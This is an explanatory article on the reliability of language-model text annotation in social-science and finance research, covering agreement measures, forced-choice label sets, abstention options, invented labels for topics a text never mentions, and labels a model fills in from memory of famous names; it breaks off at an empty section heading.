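# Reliability of Text Labels Produced by Language Models in Social-Science and Finance Research

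## How researchers use language models to label text

Text labelling, also called annotation or coding, means assigning a category or a score to each document or passage in a collection. Social scientists have done it by hand for decades. The Manifesto Project, a long-running effort in political science, has labelled more than three million sentences from party manifestos this way. Labels let researchers turn text into numbers they can use in averages, charts and regressions.

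Since 2023 many researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to label text. A language model takes in a text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is most likely to come next. If the text ends with the question "Is this passage positive or negative?", the most likely continuation is usually one of those two words, and the researcher records it as the label. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label.

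### From research question to regression

Suppose an economist wants to know whether companies that speak gloomily about their debt go on to cut investment. The texts are transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers discuss results with investors. Here is an invented passage from one:

> Orders grew again this quarter, and distributors want more than we can ship. We also raised hourly pay by six percent across our plants, which reduced our margins.

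An economist wants a passage scored on four topics: wages, demand, debt and regulation. The passage covers only wages and demand.

Researchers start with a codebook, the written rules that define each category and when it applies. In this example, "positive" means the passage describes the topic as helping the company's profits, "negative" means it describes the topic as hurting them, and "neutral" means it discusses the topic without describing an effect either way. These three labels form a closed label set, a fixed list from which every answer must come. If the instructions also require exactly one of the three for every topic, the model faces a forced choice and must label debt positive, neutral or negative even though the passage doesn't mention it. An abstention option is a permitted answer, such as "not mentioned", that gives the model a correct label for debt. With this option, the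 correct labels are negative for wages, positive for demand, and "not mentioned" for debt and regulation.

The economist then needs gold labels, assigned by careful human coders, as the standard for judging the model. For example, two finance students might each label the same 300 passages and settle their disagreements. Fang and colleagues advise fixing the required level of agreement in advance and setting aside some gold labels that are never used in writing or revising the prompt.

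The prompt is the text that the model receives. It usually contains the codebook, an instruction about the form of the answer, and the passage. A short program sends the passages to the model one at a time and stores the responses. If the output is unconstrained, the model may return a paragraph of reasoning, or "two" for one passage and "this conversation scores a 2" for the next, and someone has to convert each response into a single value. Many researchers avoid this problem with constrained decoding, which blocks every output outside a given format. The result is always a permitted value, but it can still be wrong, and if the format has no abstention option, the model cannot answer that the passage does not discuss debt.

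A researcher's first prompt often produces poor labels. Fang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. Their first prompt gave the scale but not the scoring rules. The model scored seven of ten conversations one point higher than the experts did, and scored none lower. In one written explanation, it described a goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so the score had mixed in two qualities that the researchers wanted to keep separate. After they revised the prompt, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

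Once the labels are good enough, the economist codes positive, neutral and negative as 1, 0 and −1 and averages the debt scores for each company and quarter to get an index of debt sentiment. To answer the research question, the economist then regresses next year's investment on this index. The regression does not correct for mistakes in the labels.

### The errors in the example

The same four-topic grid can go wrong in several ways. The table gives one instance of each.

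| Kind of error | How it appears in the grid |
|---|---|
| Label for an absent topic | Debt comes out "negative" because squeezed margins resemble financial trouble |
| Label filled in from memory | Debt comes out "negative" because the model's training data included news of the company's borrowing |
| Invented content | Regulation comes out "neutral", with the explanation that managers "expect no new rules" |
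| Overused fallback label | Wages, debt and regulation all come out "neutral" |
| Name followed instead of definition | Wages come out "positive" because a pay rise sounds like good news, though the codebook asks about profits |
| Unstable label | Wages come out "negative" on one run and "neutral" on the next |

The top two rows put the same wrong word in the same cell. Nobody could tell them apart from the spreadsheet alone.

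### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of labels that match the gold labels. Accuracy is misleading when a category is rare. If 90 of 100 passages do not mention debt, a model that labels every passage "not mentioned" is 90% accurate but misses all 10 passages that do mention it.

Precision and recall measure performance on one category at a time. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct. If the model labels eight passages negative on debt and six of them are, precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. If ten passages are negative on debt and the model finds six, recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two.

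F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories. With scores of 0.97 for "not mentioned", 0.70 for "positive", 0.67 for "negative" and 0.46 for "neutral", macro-F1 is 0.70. The low score for "neutral" lowers the average as much as an equally low score for the most common label would.

Kappa measures agreement between coders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

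κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each mark 90% of passages "not mentioned" at random will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. By convention, researchers call 0.6 and above substantial agreement and 0.8 and above near perfect. When a category is very rare, chance agreement is close to 100%, so a few disagreements can make kappa low even when the coders almost always agree.

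### Why the method spread

An early study did a lot to make the method respectable. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same instructions for labeling tweets and news articles, 6,183 in all, to trained research assistants, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. Measured against the assistants' labels, the model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price.

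Crowd workers were a low standard of comparison, though. On the simplest task, deciding whether a text was relevant to the topic, the model's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. Those figures cover only texts on which the trained assistants agreed, which leaves out many of the hard ones. The model was also far more consistent than it was accurate. Two runs at a low-randomness setting gave the same label 97% of the time, while two trained assistants agreed 79% of the time. That model and its scores are long out of date, but models have outperformed hired coders in other research too. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues found that models reproduced experts' labels of Spanish news articles better than outsourced coders did on all five tasks tested.

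A more demanding test is whether a model differs from human coders more than human coders differ among themselves. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had new research assistants recode all the messages that players had sent in three published experiments. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat) worked from the same materials, five times each, with the majority label as the result. Average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the assistants, and 0.682 between the assistants and the original coders.

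The original coders had worked from different instructions, which may have lowered that second figure. Baranski and colleagues therefore also compared coders in pairs, all using identical materials. Agreement was 0.681 between a model and an assistant and 0.668 between two assistants. When they reran twelve statistical tests from the original articles, model labels and assistant labels gave the same direction of effect in all twelve and agreed on statistical significance in ten. The models took 7.5 hours and cost $185, while the assistants took more than five weeks and cost over $1,000.

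This is about as good a case for the method as anyone has made, but the models did badly on one category. In a three-player bargaining game, players often discussed splitting the money two ways and leaving the third player out. The assistants found such talk in 40% of conversations, and the models found it in about 20%. The models mostly missed shorthand such as "50-50 me you?", which the assistants understood. When the researchers added an explanation of this shorthand to the prompt, the models' share rose to 43% and kappa for the category rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Using three models had not revealed the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes. Any two models agreed with each other more than two assistants did.

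Political scientists have tested the method on longer documents. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (2025; published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2026), Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues used three models to score 235 party manifestos in 21 languages on six policy issues. Each model summarised what a manifesto contained on an issue. Each model then scored every summary from 1 to 7, or returned "NA" if the summary stated no position. For most issues, the averaged scores correlated with ratings by country experts at 0.87 to 0.92. Ratings from two random halves of a pool of experts typically correlated at about 0.90, so the models had little room to do better.

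A correlation only measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if every score were a point too high. Benoit and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of scores, and found a close match on four of the six issues. In a summary for the journal's website, they reported that a repeat three months later correlated with the original above 0.95, and that such work cost hundreds of dollars, while the hand-coded projects had cost millions.

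The broadest test comes from OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GABRIEL, free software that asks OpenAI's GPT models the same question about every text in a collection and returns a spreadsheet of scores. *Scaling social science research*, OpenAI's announcement of the release, describes GPT as "highly accurate" at this work. OpenAI has a stake in the result because it sells access to the models that the software uses, and the lead author of the accompanying paper works there.

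In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) ran more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks from some 300 datasets that people had already labelled. The best models matched the human label on 85% of texts in the median task. Accuracy ranged from about 70% to about 95% across the middle half of tasks, and was around 50% at the tenth percentile, which is what a coin toss would achieve. A researcher with a new task does not know in advance where in that range it will fall. The researchers also estimated that GPT-5 could rate 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes for $3.46, compared with roughly $2,600 for human readers.

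### Random error, systematic error and unsupported labels

An accuracy of 85% also gives no information about the kinds of errors in the other 15% of labels, which can matter more for the regression than the accuracy rate does.

Random errors go in both directions over many passages. For example, the wages label may be "negative" for one passage and "neutral" for a near-identical one. When the label is an explanatory variable, these errors typically make a real relationship look weaker. Baranski and colleagues simulated this with a message category that truly raised the chance of an action by 15 percentage points. The median estimate was 11.8 points with labels from a human coder who was right 90% of the time. It fell to 7.6 points with labels from a simulated model that imperfectly imitated that coder, even though the model and the coder agreed as often as two human coders did.

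Systematic error shifts labels in a consistent direction, as with the study-goal scores that were a point too high or the two-way deals that the models missed. Collecting more texts does not remove it. For example, if the model overstates gloom about debt mainly for airlines, the regression will show a difference between airlines and other companies that exists only in the labels. These errors vary with the model and the prompt, so the choice of either can lead to a wrong research conclusion, a problem known as LLM hacking.

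An unsupported label is one that nothing in the text justifies, even if it is true. If the company in the example did borrow too much last year, a model that labels debt "negative" is right about the company, but the label is still an error because the passage doesn't support it. Gold labels may not reveal this error if the human coders also knew about the borrowing. Asirvatham and colleagues similarly distinguish an accurate measurement, which matches the benchmark, from a direct one, which comes from the content of the text.

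When a manifesto in the manifesto study did not explicitly mention an issue, GPT-4o's summaries tended to note the absence and then give a position inferred from the manifesto's overall ideological leaning. Claude's and Gemini's summaries more often only noted the absence, which led to an "NA". Benoit and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which is better, and that depends on the research question. The inference may help someone who wants the party's likely position, but it would hide the omissions that someone studying which issues parties avoid needs to measure. It would also be a problem for the economist with the earnings calls, who was studying companies that speak gloomily of their debt. A label based on old news about a company's borrowing would measure the borrowing rather than how the company talks about it.

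## Labels for topics the text never mentions

When a language model fills in the economist's grid, it continues a text that ends with something like "debt:". The most likely continuation after a field name is a value, even if the passage never mentions debt. Related material, such as the squeezed margins, can then make "negative" more likely.

The usual definition of the task assumes that the text mentions each topic to be labelled. Computer scientists call the task aspect-based sentiment analysis, where an aspect is a topic such as price or battery life. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a model receives a text and a list of aspects mentioned in it, and labels each one positive, negative or neutral. If an economist fixes the list of topics before reading the texts, most passages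 will not mention every topic on it.

*The Monetary Policy Statement Database* (Baird, Benchimol and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,693 interest-rate statements from 51 central banks and uses language models to score their sentiment on themes such as growth, financial conditions and capital flows. It finds that after 2008 the banks expressed more concern about growth and financial conditions than about capital flows. This comparison depends on the score given to statements that never mention capital flows. If that score is zero, banks will appear unconcerned about any theme they rarely discuss.

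A language model can assign a sentiment to a topic missing from the text for three reasons. The list of labels may have no label for "absent". The codebook may include one, but the output format may still require a sentiment for every topic. Or the model may be able to output "absent" but give a sentiment anyway. A researcher can fix the list or the format in minutes, but the third problem is harder to correct.

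### A list with no label for absence

Suppose the prompt offers four answers for debt, and the model gives "not mentioned" a probability of 0.90. The researcher then removes "not mentioned" from the permitted values so that the dataset contains only sentiments. Constrained decoding sets its probability to zero and divides each of the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.10.

| Answer | Before | After |
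|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0.90 | blocked |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Positive | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 |

The three sentiments keep their relative proportions, and the 0.90 disappears. If the software records the most likely answer, the spreadsheet shows "neutral", as it would for a passage that discusses debt at length without describing an effect on profits.

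The result can be worse if the software draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is a common default. A thousand passages like this one would then produce about 500 neutral labels, 400 positive and 100 negative. Coded as 0, 1 and −1, these labels average about 0.30, so the economist's debt index would be mildly positive for companies that said nothing about debt.

Saving the model's confidence along with the label doesn't help if the software calculates it after blocking all but the permitted answers. A confidence of 0.50 then looks like a close call between neutral and positive, even though both had low probabilities before the block. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can save those earlier probabilities. If the permitted answers had a combined probability of only 0.10, the label is not trustworthy.

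Also deleting "not mentioned" from the prompt changes the probabilities but does not solve the problem. The model may then put much of its probability on an opening such as "The passage does not", which constrained decoding also blocks.

### A format that requires every field

Many researchers ask for output in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A schema lists the fields, the values each may take and which fields must appear. If the schema requires a debt field and permits only three sentiments, the model must return one of the three even for a text that never mentions debt. This happens even if the prompt says to leave out absent topics, because the schema directly restricts the output. The output is valid, so the program reports no error.

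*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a schema. When the schema is only part of the prompt, a model that has difficulty with a field can skip it or return null, JSON's marker for an empty value. When the provider enforces the schema, the model has to produce every mandatory field. The researchers ran six commercial models on 35 documents both ways. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements, the share of fields it got right, fell from 86.9% to 70.0% under enforcement. The researchers suspect that keeping to the format competes with attention to the document, but they did not test this.

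The overall drop in valid outputs, from 107 to 77 out of 210, is less worrying than it looks for someone with a small grid. Of the 30 lost outputs, 26 were résumés, for which every provider rejected the schema outright. Providers reject schemas that are too large or use unsupported features, and a form with four topics and a few labels is unlikely to have either problem.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) provide a comparison on shorter texts in *LLMStructBench*. They gave mostly open models 995 synthetic work emails, such as sick-leave requests, and asked for the details in JSON. The prompt contained the schema and an example in both conditions below, and in the second the software also enforced the schema.

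| Outcome, all models together | Schema in prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong or extra values | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated unusable outputs but produced slightly fewer correct ones. Wrong values rose partly because enforcement replaced unusable outputs, which contain no values to count as wrong, with usable ones. That cannot explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 14B, a mid-sized model that almost always returned usable output. It made errors in 561 emails without enforcement and 631 with it, while the share of those emails with a missing value fell from 7.7% to 0.5%.

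Every email contained all the required details, so Tenckhoff and colleagues did not test absent topics. Their result is still a warning for anyone who labels such topics, because enforcement tends to replace gaps with plausible values. A researcher can see a gap in a spreadsheet but has to check the text to detect a made-up value.

### An option that the model does not choose

A model may fail to use "not mentioned" even when it is on the list. In an early and extreme example, JPMorgan researchers Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues gave three models 3,598 sentences from company filings (*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, 2024). Each sentence had two highlighted phrases, such as a company and a date, and the model had to choose the relation between them from a short list that always included "no/other relation".

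In one sentence, the Mississippi Power Company is incorporated on November 24, 1924 and admitted to do business in Mississippi on December 23, the highlighted date. The available relations were "formed on", "acquired on" and "no/other relation". The experts chose "no/other relation", but crowd workers chose "formed on", so people make this mistake too.

The researchers then looked only at sentences that the experts had marked "no/other relation". PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, wrongly assigned a relation to 80.7% of them when the prompt contained five worked examples with reasoning, and to between 73.8% and 79.8% with the other five prompts. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 66.2%, with the same worked examples and reasoning, to 72.5%. The smallest model, MPT Instruct, had the lowest error rates on these sentences, from 46.4% to 64.9%, although it was by far the least accurate of the three overall.

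Aguda and colleagues counted an answer as invented if it named a relation outside the list or was off topic. Constrained decoding would have prevented all of those answers by forcing the model to choose from the list, but nobody knows how many would have become "no/other relation" and how many "formed on". The wording of the task may have contributed, because the prompt asked which option "best describes the relation" between the two phrases, which implies that there is one. The models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but researchers still write prompts like that.

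People who fill in a grid of topics can also label topics the text never mentions. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle et al., 2026) compared labels from experts, students, crowd workers and a model on German restaurant reviews. Coders had to identify which of five topics (food, service, ambience, price and a general category) each sentence evaluated, and give a sentiment only for those. Two students gave a sentiment for all five topics in every sentence, marking the unmentioned ones "neutral".

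Three students labelled each batch of 200 sentences. Their agreement was between 82 and 85 out of 100 in three batches, but only 51 and 52 in the other two. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd workers' screen. If only one student in each low-agreement batch wrongly chose neutral, as seems likely from the figures, the majority vote would have removed most of the false neutral labels, while a project with one coder per text would have kept them all.

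The model in that comparison, Gemma 3 27B, worked from 30 examples and listed only the topics it found, so it did not have to enter a value for the others. Agreement across five runs was 97 out of 100, and the mix of topics was close to that of the human coders. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can give the same unsupported label in all five runs, and Donhauser and colleagues caution that high agreement does not imply high quality.

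Newer systems still fill in fields that should be left blank. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents and required a null for every field that the document left unanswered. (It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues.) The paper describes the typical failure on dense forms as "inventing a value for a field that is actually blank". Scores on dense documents ranged from 54.4% to 95.5%, and the top score went to a product of the company that built the benchmark. Working as coding agents, GPT-5.5 scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.4%.

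Those scores do not give a rate of invented values, because the scoring rules penalize a system as much for omitting the value of a single field as for inventing one. Ferguson and colleagues define an invented value as one that the model returns where the gold label is null, and an omission as a gold value missing from the output, but their main results combine both errors in one pass rate. An economist can use these definitions to count the two errors separately, which requires only a gold sample that marks absent topics as absent.

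### Why rare topics collect false labels

A model that correctly recognizes absent topics 90% of the time can still produce many false labels, because most passages don't mention most topics. For example, 2,500 passages and four topics make 10,000 text-topic pairs. Suppose the passage discusses the topic in 5% of these pairs, and the model finds 90% of them but also assigns a sentiment to 10% of the pairs where the topic is absent. It would then label 450 pairs where the topic is present and 950 where it is absent, so about 68% of its labels would be for topics the passage never mentions.

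| | Topic present (500 pairs) | Topic absent (9,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Model assigns a sentiment | 450 | 950 |
| Model answers "not mentioned" | 50 | 8,550 |

The model assigns 1,400 sentiments, but only 450 of them (32%) are for passages that discuss the topic, and some of those 450 may also be wrong. Yet the model handles 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, so a paper could report 90% accuracy for a dataset in which about two thirds of the sentiments are for topics the passage doesn't discuss.

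In general, if p is the share of pairs in which the topic is present, r is recall and f is the false-assignment rate, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the other two.

| Topic present in | f = 10% | f = 2% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 32% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% of pairs | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| 50% of pairs | 90% | 98% | 99% |

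When the text mentions the topic in 5% of pairs, the model can wrongly assign a sentiment to only about one absent topic in 200 for nine in ten of its labels to be sound. If the model has no option to abstain, it assigns a sentiment to all 10,000 pairs, and only 5% of those labels are sound.

A test can overstate a model's precision when real cases are more common in the gold sample than in the full collection, as the bottom row shows. Researchers often choose passages that mention the topic for the gold sample, since a random sample of 300 pairs would contain only about 15 real cases. If half the pairs in the gold sample are real, the model in this example has a precision of 90% on that sample but 32% on the full collection, with the same error rates.

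False labels are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the passages. A model is more likely to apply a false debt label to a passage about falling margins than to one about a new warehouse. With 950 false labels and 450 correct ones, the economist's debt index could largely measure talk about margins. If companies with falling margins also cut investment, the regression would show a relationship between pessimistic talk about debt and investment even if none exists.

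### When more than one label fits

Forced choice also causes problems when a passage supports several labels. Suppose the managers say, "We refinanced at a higher rate, but nothing falls due before 2031." The higher rate hurts profits, and the distant repayment date may help them. A coder who may give only one label has to choose between the two, and the spreadsheet won't show that the passage supported both.

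*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, in which the coder picks one label, with response sets, in which the coder marks every reasonable label. The paper studies language models that rate the output of other models, but the argument applies to any labelling task. Suppose 50 of 100 coders are sure a sentence is positive and the other 50 are sure it is negative. Forced choice would give about the same split if all 100 considered both labels reasonable and tossed a coin. Response sets distinguish the two cases, because coders in the second would mark both labels.

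The researchers prove that forced-choice answers reveal what coders consider reasonable only if the list has an option for every combination of answers that a coder might want to mark. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" and telling coders to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The proof assumes that coders make no slips. In simulations, one human rating per item with the fuller list was as useful for picking the best model as three ratings per item with the shorter list.

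Texts that fit more than one label matter in choosing a model because people and models may label them differently. If coders tend to choose "negative" when both "negative" and "positive" fit, and a model tends to choose "positive", their labels will disagree even where they interpret the text the same way. A model that interprets the text less accurately can then agree with the coders more often because it happens to share their tendency.

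Guerdan and colleagues used online comments that people had rated for toxicity to show how large the effect could be. The dataset had merged "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". They compared five models by how often each made the same toxic-or-not decision as the human raters.

If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the usual agreement measure and was also the best model, matching the human decision on 61% of comments. If 30% would have accepted it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored highest on that measure but matched the human decision on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The 30% is an assumption, so we cannot tell from the forced-choice ratings which model is better.

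### Abstention options

To remedy this, the label set should have separate options for three situations that a single catch-all would mix up. "Not mentioned" is for a passage that doesn't mention the topic, "mixed" is for one that points both ways, as with the refinancing, and "cannot determine" is for one that mentions the topic too vaguely for anyone to choose. The codebook should give an example of each. The restaurant-review coders had a "conflict" label for opposing sentiments about the same topic. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, gave coders of TED talks an "ambiguous" label, for sentences that fit more than one category, and an "uncertain" label.

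Listing abstention as an option also makes abstentions easy to count. When models answer in their own words, someone has to decide which answers count as abstentions. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, researchers hand-sorted 300 responses into full abstentions, partial abstentions and answers to check the automatic judge that sorted the rest.

Models offered an "Unknown" option sometimes abstain when they could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this by collecting questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", removing that option and asking again. The models were then right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models could answer a share q of these questions and guessed the rest, then q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.66, so q is 0.32. Under this simple assumption,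 about a third of the abstentions were unnecessary and the rest were justified.

When the researchers asked the models to explain their abstentions, the models answered in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the question was unanswerable, although every question had a correct answer. A researcher therefore learns little by asking a model whether its "not mentioned" label was justified. Because every question was answerable, the test measures only the harm of offering the option. To measure the benefit as well, a researcher would have to have a model label the same passages with and without "not mentioned" and compare both sets with gold labels that mark absent topics. Aguda and colleagues offered "no/other relation" in every prompt, so their figures do not show how much worse the models would have done without it.

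In the example of 10,000 pairs, suppose that a clearer "not mentioned" option cuts the false-assignment rate from 10% to 2% but also lowers recall from 90% to 75%. The model then assigns 565 sentiments instead of 1,400, and the share that concern topics the text mentions rises from 32% (450) to 66% (375). Losing another 75 real mentions is usually worthwhile for that gain, unless the lost passages differ from the others. If the model abstains mainly when managers hedge, for example, the index will overrepresent blunt statements.

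A model can also be trained to recognize when a topic is absent. Liskowski and Jankowski, of the data company Snowflake, added an "unknown" label for absent topics and a "mixed" label for conflicting ones. They paired each text in a quarter of their training data with two to four randomly chosen topics that it did not contain, and labeled those topics "unknown". Another language model checked that the text did not mention them even indirectly. Their best model reached 93% accuracy over all five labels on their own test data, compared with 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

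That lead comes partly from training on the same kind of data as the test, and the overall figure does not show how well the model handles the "unknown" label. Randomly chosen topics are probably easy to reject, but a related topic, such as debt in a passage about margins, is harder. This approach requires training data and computing power, so it suits a company that labels millions of reviews better than it suits an economist with one set of transcripts.

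An option to abstain is never fully reliable when the model's training data included information about the company in the text, because an answer based on that data can seem as well founded as one based on the passage.

### Nullable fields

When the output is JSON, the schema must also allow for absent topics. The safest design requires a field for every topic and permits null, or "not mentioned", as a value. Optional fields also let the model skip a topic, but the researcher then can't tell whether the model classified the topic as absent or missed it. Ferguson and colleagues keep these cases apart by distinguishing an explicit null from a missing field. Zhang and colleagues score both as null, which is simpler but loses that distinction.

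A nullable field is easy to add. The main risk is that a script or statistics package will later convert nulls to zero. Zero means "neutral" in the economist's index, so this can make a text that never mentions a topic count as neutral on it. A null also doesn't show why a cell is empty. A written label such as "not mentioned" is safer on both counts, since no program will average it by accident and it can be used alongside a separate "cannot determine" label.

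### Asking first whether the topic is present

The third remedy is to split the question in two. The researcher first asks the model whether the passage discusses the company's debt, and asks for the sentiment only if the answer is yes. This makes "no" one of two ordinary answers, whereas in a single prompt "not mentioned" would be the only option that isn't a sentiment. Imamovic and colleagues used this order with human coders, who first decided whether a sentence expressed any evaluation and then chose its category. All the coders worked this way, so the study does not show how much the order helped.

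The manifesto study by Benoit and colleagues shows how a two-step design can fail. When GPT-4o's summary inferred a position on an issue the manifesto never mentioned, the scoring model could draw on that inference. A first step that only answers yes or no to whether the text mentions the issue would not pass on an inferred position.

Asking about presence first adds few questions when topics are rare. With one question per pair, the economist would ask 10,000 questions about presence. At the error rates in the earlier example, 1,400 pairs would then need a question about sentiment, for a total of 11,400 questions. The increase is larger if a single prompt previously covered all four topics of a passage, because the presence questions alone would raise the number of prompts from 2,500 to 10,000. Asking about the presence of all four topics in one prompt avoids most of that increase, though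 the model must again fill in a grid.

The second prompt should still include "not mentioned" so that it can catch some of the first step's mistakes. If it rejects half of the 950 false cases and wrongly rejects a tenth of the 450 real ones, 405 of the remaining 880 cases will be real, or 46%, up from 32%. The actual improvement may be smaller, because a model that mislabeled a passage about margins as mentioning debt is likely to do so again. Requiring the model to quote the passage helps the researcher check the label, although models can get quotations wrong too.

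Splitting the question also means that if the first step misses a passage about debt, the passage never reaches the later prompts and the mistake cannot be corrected. The codebook therefore has to define what counts as discussing a topic, including when the text does not name it. A restaurant review that reads "It tasted really good" is about food without naming it, and a manager who speaks of "headroom under our covenants" is talking about debt without using the word. The presence question should include one or two such cases as examples.

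A keyword search takes the least computation of any first step and gives the same result every time, but it would miss the manager with the covenants. The software that Baird and colleagues built for central bank statements includes a filter by keyword or grammatical pattern that runs before any text goes to a language model. To estimate how much such a filter misses, a researcher can read a random sample of the passages it rejected. If one in 100 rejected passages contains a missed mention, a sample of 300 would contain about three. A small sample can therefore reveal a bad filter, though finding no misses in it would not prove that the filter is good.

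## Labels filled in from the model's memory

A model may produce labels that the text doesn't support because it draws on information from its training data. For example, it may label a company's debt "negative" because that data included news of the company's borrowing. The label may even be true of the company.

In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Wang and Song distinguish whether the text supports a label from whether the label is true of the person or company named. The label "negative" on debt can therefore be supported and true, supported but false, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

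| | Company has a debt problem | Company has no debt problem |
|---|---|---|
| Managers complain about debt | Valid and true | Valid, though the managers are wrong |
| Managers never mention debt | Invalid but true | Invalid and false |

The economist is studying how managers talk, so the label is valid in both cases in the top row, even if the managers are wrong about their company. In the bottom-left case, which Wang and Song call a memory shortcut, the model fills a gap in the text with something it learned in training.

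### An experiment with famous names

Wang and Song took the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views over a year and dropped five entries that turned out not to be individuals. For each of the remaining 995, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out everything the model had to label and mentioned only details such as the person joining a community choir.

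They then put up to four other names into the same texts: one that shared the celebrity's first name, one that shared the surname, one with a small spelling change, and an unrelated synthetic name. The wording was otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in the labels had to come from the name.

Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each received 121,594 different prompts in late October 2026. They labelled the person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender. The instructions were to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and every question had a "cannot determine" option. In a separate test, each model recognized at least 92% of the celebrities from their names alone.

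When the text contradicted the celebrity's real life, no model gave a remembered label. When the text was silent, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country every time. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for synthetic names, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation "entertainment", explaining that she "is identified as an entertainer".

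In total, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 such labels to texts with celebrity names. Of these, 354 (98.6%) were correct about the celebrity, but the text supported none of them.

A likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of text is that the word "plumber" is a much stronger clue to the answer than a name. When the text lacks that word, the name is the best clue left. Researchers who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on texts that contradict its training data would therefore have found nothing wrong.

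The codebook has to state whether a name alone counts as evidence that something is "clearly implied". Most texts that mention Sheryl Crow are about the singer, so her name can fairly be read as implying that she is a singer. In a collection of music journalism, that label would usually be right about the person, but it would still be wrong for a researcher who studies what articles tell their readers.

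These errors are also more common for better-known people. The occupation effect was 30.7 points for people who had steady public attention all year and 7.3 points for those who drew attention in a single month. It was zero for the 14 celebrities that GPT-5.6 Luna did not recognize. A researcher who used these labels to compare coverage of famous and obscure people would find more biographical detail in texts about the famous, even if the texts were identical.

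The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because Wang and Song counted a memory shortcut only when the label exactly matched the celebrity's record. It is also artificial, since the texts were two or three sentences long, the names were among the best known in the world, and each prompt ran only once.

### Scores without an abstention option

Celebrity names did affect Gemini's numerical ratings, despite its clean record on the earlier task. In another part of the experiment, the models rated job applicants from 1 to 10 for a senior leadership role, "based only on the note". Some notes mentioned only hobbies, such as baking bread. For these notes, giving the applicant a celebrity's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 0.22 points, but this increase was not statistically significant in the part of the sample that Wang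 and Song had reserved for confirming their results.

The increases are small, but the rating scale had no "cannot determine" option, so a model had to give a number even when it had no evidence. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5. Many sentiment scores in finance have the same design, and a name could still affect a model's scores even if the model passes a test with categories.

### Threats, rewards and two remedies

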